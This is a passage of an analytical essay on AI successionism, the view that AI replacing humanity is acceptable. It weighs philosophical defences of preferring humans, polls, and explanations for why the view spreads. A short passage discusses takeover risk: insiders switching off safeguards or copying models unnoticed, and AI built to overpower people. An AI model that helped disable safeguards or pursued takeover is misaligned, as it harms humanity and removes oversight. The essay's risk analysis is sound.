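This argument shows that victims of violence can resist without being bigots. It doesn't apply to Derek Shiller's proposal, in which humanity dies out voluntarily and nobody violates anyone's rights. Anyone who objects to that proposal has to defend preferring humans simply because they are human.

### Williams on taking our own side

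The philosopher Bernard Williams offered such a defence in *The Human Prejudice* (2006), an essay published after his death. His aliens are harder to resist than Alexander's because they are wiser and better than we are. They conclude that the universe would be better off without our prejudices, or without us. Williams suspected that philosophers who reject any special concern for humans might collaborate with the aliens.

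Williams denied that there is any cosmic point of view from which some beings matter more than others. People who put humans first therefore need not claim that humans are more important absolutely, only that humans matter more to us. If we hear that a human being is in a burning building, we send help without first asking how intelligent she is.

Critics demand a better reason for preferring humans, and usually suggest a quality such as rationality or self-awareness. Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016) explains that Williams responds by asking why those qualities should count. If they count because we care about them, then human beings count too, because we also care about them. If they are "simply better", the critic is again assuming a cosmic scale of value and imagining that the universe values our abilities. According to the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, Williams told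 an audience that the critics are the ones who try to project human attitudes onto the universe.

Williams also attacked the ideal of an impartial observer who shares everyone's suffering. He thought such an observer would experience an unendurable nightmare and want to annihilate the planet. Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu object that Williams considers only theories on which nothing but suffering counts. An observer who also felt everyone's happiness might want to keep the planet, although he might prefer to fill it with Shiller's happier beings.

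Williams's critics do not need a cosmic scale either. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes, objects that we can take the badness of suffering as a starting point in ethics without saying anything about what the universe wants. This seems right. If no moral view has cosmic backing, both humanists and their critics begin from things they care about, and Williams has shown that favouring humans is intelligible without showing that everyone ought to do it. That may be all a humanist needs against someone who calls her irrational. (Diamond (2018), in *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice*, thinks readers have misunderstood the essay.)

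Williams did not think loyalty to humans excuses cruelty to other beings. He regarded sympathy for animals as a human disposition that we have reason to extend, and the same would presumably apply to AIs that could suffer.

### Panickssery's chimps and llamas

In *why i am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery defends the same kind of loyalty in more personal terms. She agrees that a definition of moral value that required biological humans would be hard to justify. But she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar qualities. She would not sterilise or kill her family so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she feels the same about humanity. She does not claim that this preference follows from an objective theory of value, but she expects most people to share it.

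Panickssery traces the preference for humans to biology, but that doesn't settle whether we should keep it. A commenter on her post reported having an equally hardwired desire to hurt vigorous opponents and working hard to suppress it. Another replied that we can drop an instinct that sabotages our other aims and keep one that doesn't. The first commenter answered that preferring humans might also conflict with other aims, such as wanting more joy and variety in the world.

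She does not want humanity to stay as it is. She would accept extremely gradual improvement if each generation came from the one before and endorsed the next, as when our ape ancestors evolved into humans. She contrasts this with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and morally good, then peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. The llamas may be as admirable as we are, but the chimps have still lost everything.

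By this standard, how our successors come about matters more than what they end up being like. Panickssery says she might accept a fast simulation in which her uploaded family evolved and its descendants came back to repopulate the world, if the simulation was accurate and every intermediate person really lived. She is unsure about editing herself gene by gene into her own remote descendant, but leans towards yes if she could seriously reflect on each step. She doubts that anyone will build AI this way.

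One difficulty is that many small approvals can add up to a change nobody approved. Suppose each generation keeps 90% of the values of the one before and is content with the change. If the changes never reverse, only 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%, of the original values remain after 20 generations, and the first generation might be horrified by the last. People might also endorse a step because they have no real alternative, for instance when they already depend on AI for their income. Panickssery's condition therefore needs some guarantee that each generation could refuse a step.

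Even a free majority could threaten people like her. One commenter thought most humans might eventually regard having an unenhanced child as abuse. Another suggested dividing the universe so that people who want their friends and families to flourish in biological bodies would get everything within a billion light years, and impartial transhumanists would get the rest. If we can reach only about 10 billion light years, as a third commenter believed, the traditionalists' share of the volume would be (1/10)<sup>3</sup>, or a thousandth. They would hardly miss the rest. But one commenter rejected the trade because Panickssery's side would risk everything it cares about for a utopia it does not particularly want.

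### Could a racist say the same?

The strongest objection to Panickssery and Williams is that a racist could use their argument. He too prefers his own kind, may feel that the preference is natural, and can say that he makes no claim about what matters to the universe.

Savulescu makes this objection to Williams. According to Grau, Williams noticed that racists and sexists, when challenged, usually invent a further reason, such as a false claim about intelligence. People who favour humans seldom do, because "it's a human being" seems reason enough. Savulescu replies that a racist could also skip the invented reasons and just say "he's white". Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes work in practice, not what is possible, and that Williams conceded the difference might not clear humanism of prejudice. Grau is probably right about what Williams meant, but this doesn't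 answer the objection, because a racist who stopped lying about intelligence would be no more justified.

It seems better to look at what a preference permits people to do. A mother may spend her savings on her own child while other children go without, but she may not take another child's kidney to give to him. A people wrongs nobody by wanting its language and customs to survive and teaching them to its children, but it does wrong if it drives out its neighbours for the same purpose. Williams compared loyalty to humanity with loyalty to an ethnic or cultural group, and he knew that lies and violence often accompany such loyalties.

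By this test, humans who decline to build their own replacements are not like racists, because their choice has no victims. A total utilitarian would count the happy lives they fail to create against them, but would have to say the same about a couple who decide not to have children. People who enslaved or tormented AIs that could suffer would be much more like racists, even if they cared deeply about humanity.

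Preferring humans would be harder to defend if conscious AIs lived among us, obeyed the law and asked for the vote. "Only humans may govern" would then sound uncomfortably similar to what some racists say, that they wish nobody harm and only want their own kind in charge. A humanist would need some other reason to refuse, for example that an AI might copy itself a million times before an election, or that nobody could yet tell whether it meant what it said. These are respectable reasons as long as they remain true. They would apply equally to a human who could copy himself, which suggests they are not a prejudice against AIs.

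### The humanists of 2026

Pope Leo XIV gives humans a far higher status than Williams did. His first encyclical, the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. He signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, which dealt with the condition of industrial workers. The new letter's central claim, quoted in LaPresse's *AI Pope risk of new forms of dehumanisation* (2026), is that we have an urgent duty to remain profoundly human and to safeguard a humanity that "no machine will ever be able to replace in its splendour".

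If this is a judgement of value, no advance in AI would refute it, since a machine could do all our work without being a substitute for us. But the Pope bases human worth on creation by God and on Christ, in whom he says humanity is fully revealed. The teaching notes on Williams list God's incarnation as a human being among the traditional arguments for our cosmic importance, which Williams thought we didn't need. A Christian therefore has a stronger reason to put humans first than Williams offers, and a reader without that faith has to rely on a reason like his.

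*Encyclical Letter Magnifica Humanitas of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV* (2026) also calls for "the acceptance of human limitations as a natural and positive reality". Moravec and Max More wanted almost the opposite. Taken strictly, the advice would count against glasses and vaccines, which the Church does not oppose, so following it requires some way to distinguish limits worth accepting from conditions worth curing.

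Three days after the encyclical came out, Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) called for "a new humanism" to oppose the successionists. The philosopher Shannon Vallor had already outlined one that leaves room for change in *The AI Mirror* (2024). She borrows the idea of autofabrication from José Ortega y Gasset, a Spanish philosopher who thought that humans have no fixed script and must keep making themselves. She compares today's AI systems to mirrors because they reflect patterns in what people have already said and done. If we rely on them to decide what to become, she argues, we will tend to repeat our past.

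Comparing AI to a mirror reverses the successionist picture, since AI then stands for the past and people for whatever is new. The comparison suits a model that imitates human writing, and it also explains why the model can seem so much like our child. It fits less well when a machine works out something no human had thought of.

Vallor's idea of self-making is also rather close to Pico della Mirandola's, which Samuel counts among the roots of successionism. People who make themselves may become very strange, or decide to leave nonhuman heirs. A humanism that allows change can presumably accept either outcome if people really choose it, which is roughly Panickssery's condition, but it cannot accept a few companies making the choice for everyone else.

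## How many people hold the view, and does it matter?

Nobody knows how many people would accept AI replacing humanity. David Price's Wall Street Journal essay, quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, calls this view "a niche position in the AI world" with some influential believers. Torres (2025) places it "closer to the mainstream" in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*. Laine, who dislikes the idea about as much as Torres does, thinks successionists are still few but gaining influence.

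They disagree partly because they count different people. Torres counts anyone who wants successors of any kind to supplant our species. That includes Thiel, who wants an immortal body, and Altman, who has signed up to have his brain preserved for uploading. It even includes Yudkowsky, who once said he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only way, and a reliable one, to get superintelligences that care about one another and have fun. He is campaigning to stop superintelligence, so he evidently doesn't think anyone has found such a way. A group that includes both Yudkowsky and Faggella is bound to be large, but we can infer little about what people will do from their belonging to it.

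It seems more useful to count only people who would accept a takeover by AIs that were never human, but there is little evidence about them.

### The Worthy Successor symposia

Daniel Faggella held his first symposium on the "worthy successor" in June 2025 at a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. He told *Wired*, in a report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, that the event was about "posthuman transition" and not about AI that forever serves as humanity's tool. Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity’s Future* (2025) puts the attendance at about 100. Faggella claimed that every leading Western lab was represented, along with most of the philosophers who matter in debates about AGI, but he was promoting his own event.

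We know more about the second symposium, held that September at the New York Academy of Sciences, because Sigal Samuel attended it and described it in Vox. She reports that the attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, and think tanks that help shape the US government's AI policy. The organisers let her name only the keynote speakers, so readers can't check who the others were or how senior they were.

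Afterwards she had drinks with Faggella and about two dozen of the guests. A researcher from a major AI company told her that "on the cosmic level" he was okay with humans not surviving at all. He reasoned that the human spirit would live on in some sense because AIs had learned from human text.

This is probably the best single piece of evidence, since a journalist heard it directly from someone who works at a leading lab. It shows that at least one such person exists. Attendance is much weaker evidence, because people go to events out of curiosity or to meet one another. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, went to New York and told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool. Samuel opposes successionism too. Even some who stayed for drinks did not call themselves successionists. A biologist wanted humans to merge with AI, although he expected only a select group to make it through.

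Faggella told Carson that this was "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". He said it to praise Carson's courage, but if he was right, successionists are a minority everywhere else, including at the AI companies.

The size of the events doesn't help much either in estimating how many people hold the view. If all 100 guests in San Francisco had been convinced successionists from AI companies, they would have made up 1% of a workforce of 10,000 (a round number for illustration). The full share could still be higher, since many people who hold the view presumably weren't invited.

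Futurism's *Perchance to Dream* quotes Faggella's remark to *Wired* that people at the big labs know AGI is likely to end humanity but "don't talk about it because the incentives don't permit it". No company would enjoy the publicity, so this may be true of some of them. However, his claim is nearly impossible to test, because employees who keep quiet about a belief look just like employees who don't have it. He was also describing a forecast rather than approval of the outcome, and people such as Critch make the same forecast with dismay.

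### Hearsay and guesses

Jaron Lanier said in a Vox interview, which Torres quotes, that he meets many people working in AI who believe "it would be good to wipe out people". He said some of them don't want a "bio baby" in case it makes them feel attached to the biological world, and consider it unethical to have human babies at all.

Lanier has spent decades around the technology industry, so he has had many chances to hear such things. But he gave no names or numbers, and he has been attacking beliefs of this kind since 2000. He may also remember a conversation about wiping out humanity better than the many in which nobody brought it up.

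Critch's estimates refer to more than one group. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he expects 1% to 10% of all humans, not of AI developers, to "gradually and willfully tolerate" an economy that no longer needs people. That would be 80 million to 800 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people. He expects this group to gain power until machines replace its members too. The figure is a forecast, not a count of people who hold the view now, and people can tolerate an outcome without thinking it good.

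Some people also claim that 5% to 10% of developers would find it acceptable for AI to supplant us. The figure seems to come from Critch's recollection of his many conversations with AI professionals about extinction. It may well be roughly right, but people who discuss extinction with Critch are not a random sample of the profession, and he did not ask them all the same question and record their answers.

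### What surveys of researchers have asked

No published survey of AI researchers appears to have asked whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity. The best-known survey, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2023, covered 2,778 researchers' views on the future of the field. One question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Half of the respondents put the chance at 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which objects to the way the survey framed the question. These answers don't show whether respondents would welcome or dread such an outcome.

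Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) provide some indirect evidence about values in *Why They Disagree*. They used language models to analyse interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast, whose guests include many prominent AI researchers and executives. The models broke each argument into premises and sorted these into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic and 106 were pessimistic. The two sides disagreed mostly about forecasts and causes. For example, Yann LeCun thinks people can manage the risks and Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently, but both treat human extinction as unacceptable.

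If many of the optimists secretly didn't mind human extinction, we might expect more of the disagreement to concern values. But this method could easily miss such people. The guests left about 42% of their value premises unstated, and the models filled these in by assuming that each speaker's argument was coherent. If an optimist didn't state his view on extinction, a model would probably fill in that he opposed it. Podcast guests also have reputations to protect, and their views may differ from those of the engineers who work for them.

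Any percentage for AI developers is a guess until someone runs a better survey, which wouldn't be expensive. An anonymous survey could ask engineers to suppose that AIs were conscious and had better lives than ours, and then ask whether it would be acceptable for them to replace us by force, to replace us as people gradually stopped having children, or to govern us while we lived on. It could ask the same questions about uploaded humans, to separate the successionists from the transhumanists.

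### What the public thinks

Surveys of the public are much better, although their questions aren't quite the right ones either. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research poll of just over 2,000 people selected to be representative of American adults. The poll asked about the futures that AI companies describe as success, not about disasters.

| Subject | Main result |
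|---|---|
| A world without work | 65% opposed, 20% in favour, 15% unsure |
| Humans making all major decisions | 68% in favour |
| A future run by AI | 67% negative |
| Legal rights for AI | 72% opposed |
| Living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% opposed |
| A button that stops AI from advancing | 58% would push it |
| Superintelligent AI agents | 45% want none to exist |

For a simple random sample of this size, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points, so chance can't explain majorities this large. They are strong evidence that most Americans reject control successionism, but they don't show how many accept it. Of the 35% who did not object on the question about work, nearly half were unsure. The 41% who did not reject a world run by superintelligent AI may also include many unsure people.

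None of these results is about human extinction. A person could dislike living under AI rule and have no opinion about a future without humans. A survey would need a separate question to measure support for Derek Shiller's proposal for voluntary extinction.

Other recent polls are mostly about risk. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a September poll of 2,064 adults by Public First for Politico, in which 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, another 20% saw a significant risk, and 26% saw a moderate one. These answers are forecasts, although the people who gave them probably don't want them to come true.

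People also fairly consistently favor restraining AI development. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults found that 55% thought slowing AI down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). In the Politico poll, 48% wanted a pause and 31% wanted development to continue. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of American voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI.

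CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, whereas a majority in the Blue Rose poll would push the stop button. Opinion may have hardened in the two months between the polls. But the wording probably also matters, since many people who would choose "slow down" from a list might push a stop button if the alternative was to let AI race ahead.

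The closest thing to a poll about AI control in everyday life is an earlier Quinnipiac survey of 1,397 adults. Thubron, in *Americans are using AI more, but fear of job losses is growing*, reports that 15% would be willing to have an AI program as their direct supervisor and 80% would not. Letting software assign your shifts is a much smaller step than letting it succeed humanity, so presumably fewer people would accept the latter.

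Public opinion can't settle whether successionism is correct, because majorities have been wrong about moral questions before. But Teslo argues it would be unfair to impose something so momentous on people who have no say in it. Developers who think a world run by AI would be good for humanity should at least know that most Americans say they don't want one.

### Two explanations of why it spreads

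In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit treats ideas like organisms that compete for space in people's minds. An idea spreads more easily if it relieves a tension, and people who build AI despite fearing it feel a lot of tension because they also want to think of themselves as good. He expects this discomfort to be greatest among people close to the development of advanced AI, and to grow as advanced AI gets nearer.

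Kulveit lists other sources of discomfort. People feel sad at the thought of becoming obsolete, dread a future with nothing of value in it, and want to be on the winning side of history. They have also learned from the last few centuries that technological progress is usually good, so they find it hard to believe that this time it might not be.

A successful ideology would therefore let AI developers believe that they are heroes, that history is on their side and that the future will be good. People can assemble it from older ideas and attitudes, such as disgust at human cruelty, the fight against racism, Moravec's mind children and the belief that progress is inevitable. Kulveit adds that chatbots may now spread milder versions, for instance by telling users about a partnership between humans and AIs or about cosmic evolution.

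He acknowledges that developers have more common ways to relieve the tension, such as telling themselves that the risk is small or that it's better if responsible people get there first. Some seem not to relieve it at all. Teslo describes an interview with Tao Lin, a researcher on Anthropic's safeguards team, who expects AI to make nearly everyone permanently unemployable. "People should be angry at me and everyone else developing AI," he said, adding that he lives in a bubble and won't meet those people. He seems to cope through distance, without claiming that the outcome is good.

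Laine looks for the causes of successionism in culture. In San Francisco, gleaming driverless cars pass people living in misery on the streets, which makes it easy to conclude that people are the problem. He also blames a habit of trusting procedures over anyone's judgement, which might lead people to leave every decision to a machine. But he thinks the deepest source is what he calls neo-Pythagoreanism, after the Greek cult that found perfection in numbers. A child with a gift for mathematics finds it purer and more orderly than life at school, and it gives her real power over nature. As an adult, she may come to feel that goodness must also be found in that mathematical world, and that human beings are only a rough approximation of it. Laine says he feels this attraction himself. Finally, successionism resembles the campaigns that extended moral concern to women, racial minorities and animals,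 which makes it sound like the next step.

Both explanations are plausible, but neither author offers data. To test Kulveit's, someone could ask AI developers how dangerous they think their work is and how they would feel about AI replacing humanity. If he is right, successionism should be more common among developers who think AI is dangerous than among developers who think it's safe or people outside the industry who fear it. Developers should also tend to drop the view after they leave the industry. If those who hold the view usually adopted it before they entered the field, that would count against his explanation.

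Moravec and Shiller fit awkwardly with Kulveit's explanation. Moravec welcomed machine heirs when he thought they were decades away, and Shiller was a philosopher with no dangerous machine to justify. But Kulveit is explaining why an idea spreads, not who thought of it first, so he can treat both men as sources of material.

Laine's explanation would gain support if successionism were more common among AI researchers in San Francisco than among those elsewhere, or more common among mathematicians than among engineers with the same exposure to AI. The part about San Francisco looks weakest, since Moravec worked in Pittsburgh and Sutton has spent most of the past two decades in Alberta. Distrust of human judgement might explain why someone would want AI officials, but it fits effective accelerationists badly, because they distrust regulators and central planning. The attraction of mathematics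 seems a better guess, but most mathematicians have no wish to see humanity replaced, so there must be other causes too.

Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) suggests another cause. Humanism taught people to find value in what humans can do, so someone who expects machines to do all of it better has no obvious answer to what is left for us. If this is right, the view should appeal most to people who measure human worth by ability, and might lose its appeal if they found another measure.

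None of these explanations bears on whether successionism is true. Kulveit says he is setting aside his view that it is false and dangerous, and Laine says that an idea's history doesn't discredit it. A commenter on Kulveit's essay pointed out that one could tell a similar story about AI safety. Its supporters also get to be heroes at a turning point in history, who understand something others have missed. Kulveit replied that he had similar worries and had been making notes on them. Explanations like these should make successionists and their opponents check their reasoning more carefully, but they still have to answer the arguments.

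### Has it changed anything?

Samuel argues in Vox that the successionists "are building real political power". The evidence is mostly about money and friendships. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed effective accelerationist thinkers among his "patron saints". Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, has invested in the computer company of Guillaume Verdon, the founder of effective accelerationism. Samuel also writes that technology billionaires have won favour with the Trump administration, clearing the way for their plans.

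However, the article names no law or government decision that anyone made because they believed AI should replace us, and no other public source seems to document one. Tan might have invested in Verdon's company because he thinks efficient computers will sell. Trump opposes strict limits on AI, but according to The Blaze, the reason he gives is that America should lead the AI race. A government can want that without wanting AI to replace humanity.

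The same is true of the companies. Most say they want to align AI with human values, which Faggella's circle considers a mistake. Nobody has shown that a lab weakened a safeguard because its managers were content for AI to replace humanity. Commercial pressure would explain most such decisions just as well, so any influence from successionism would be hard to detect.

A small minority could still matter, depending on how an organisation makes decisions. Suppose that 5% of engineers are successionists and that 20 engineers join a project at random. The chance that at least one is a successionist is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. The chance that successionists make up a majority is less than one in a billion. Their views would hardly matter if the team voted on everything, but they might matter a great deal if one person could switch off a safeguard or copy a model without anyone noticing.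 People also recruit their friends, so successionists would probably make up well over 5% of some teams. However, most people who are "okay with" an outcome do nothing to bring it about.

A lab can reduce this risk by requiring two people to approve any dangerous action. It wouldn't have to ask anyone about their philosophy, and the rule would also protect the lab against spies and careless employees.

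Some opponents want legal restrictions. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited living scientists, told Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) that "this should be criminalized", in response to Larry Page and Richard Sutton. Asked what exactly he wanted to outlaw, Bengio named efforts to build AI systems that could overpower us and that have their own self-interest by design. Such a law would still allow people to argue for successionism. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders went further and proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, whether a company wanted it to succeed humanity or to obey it.
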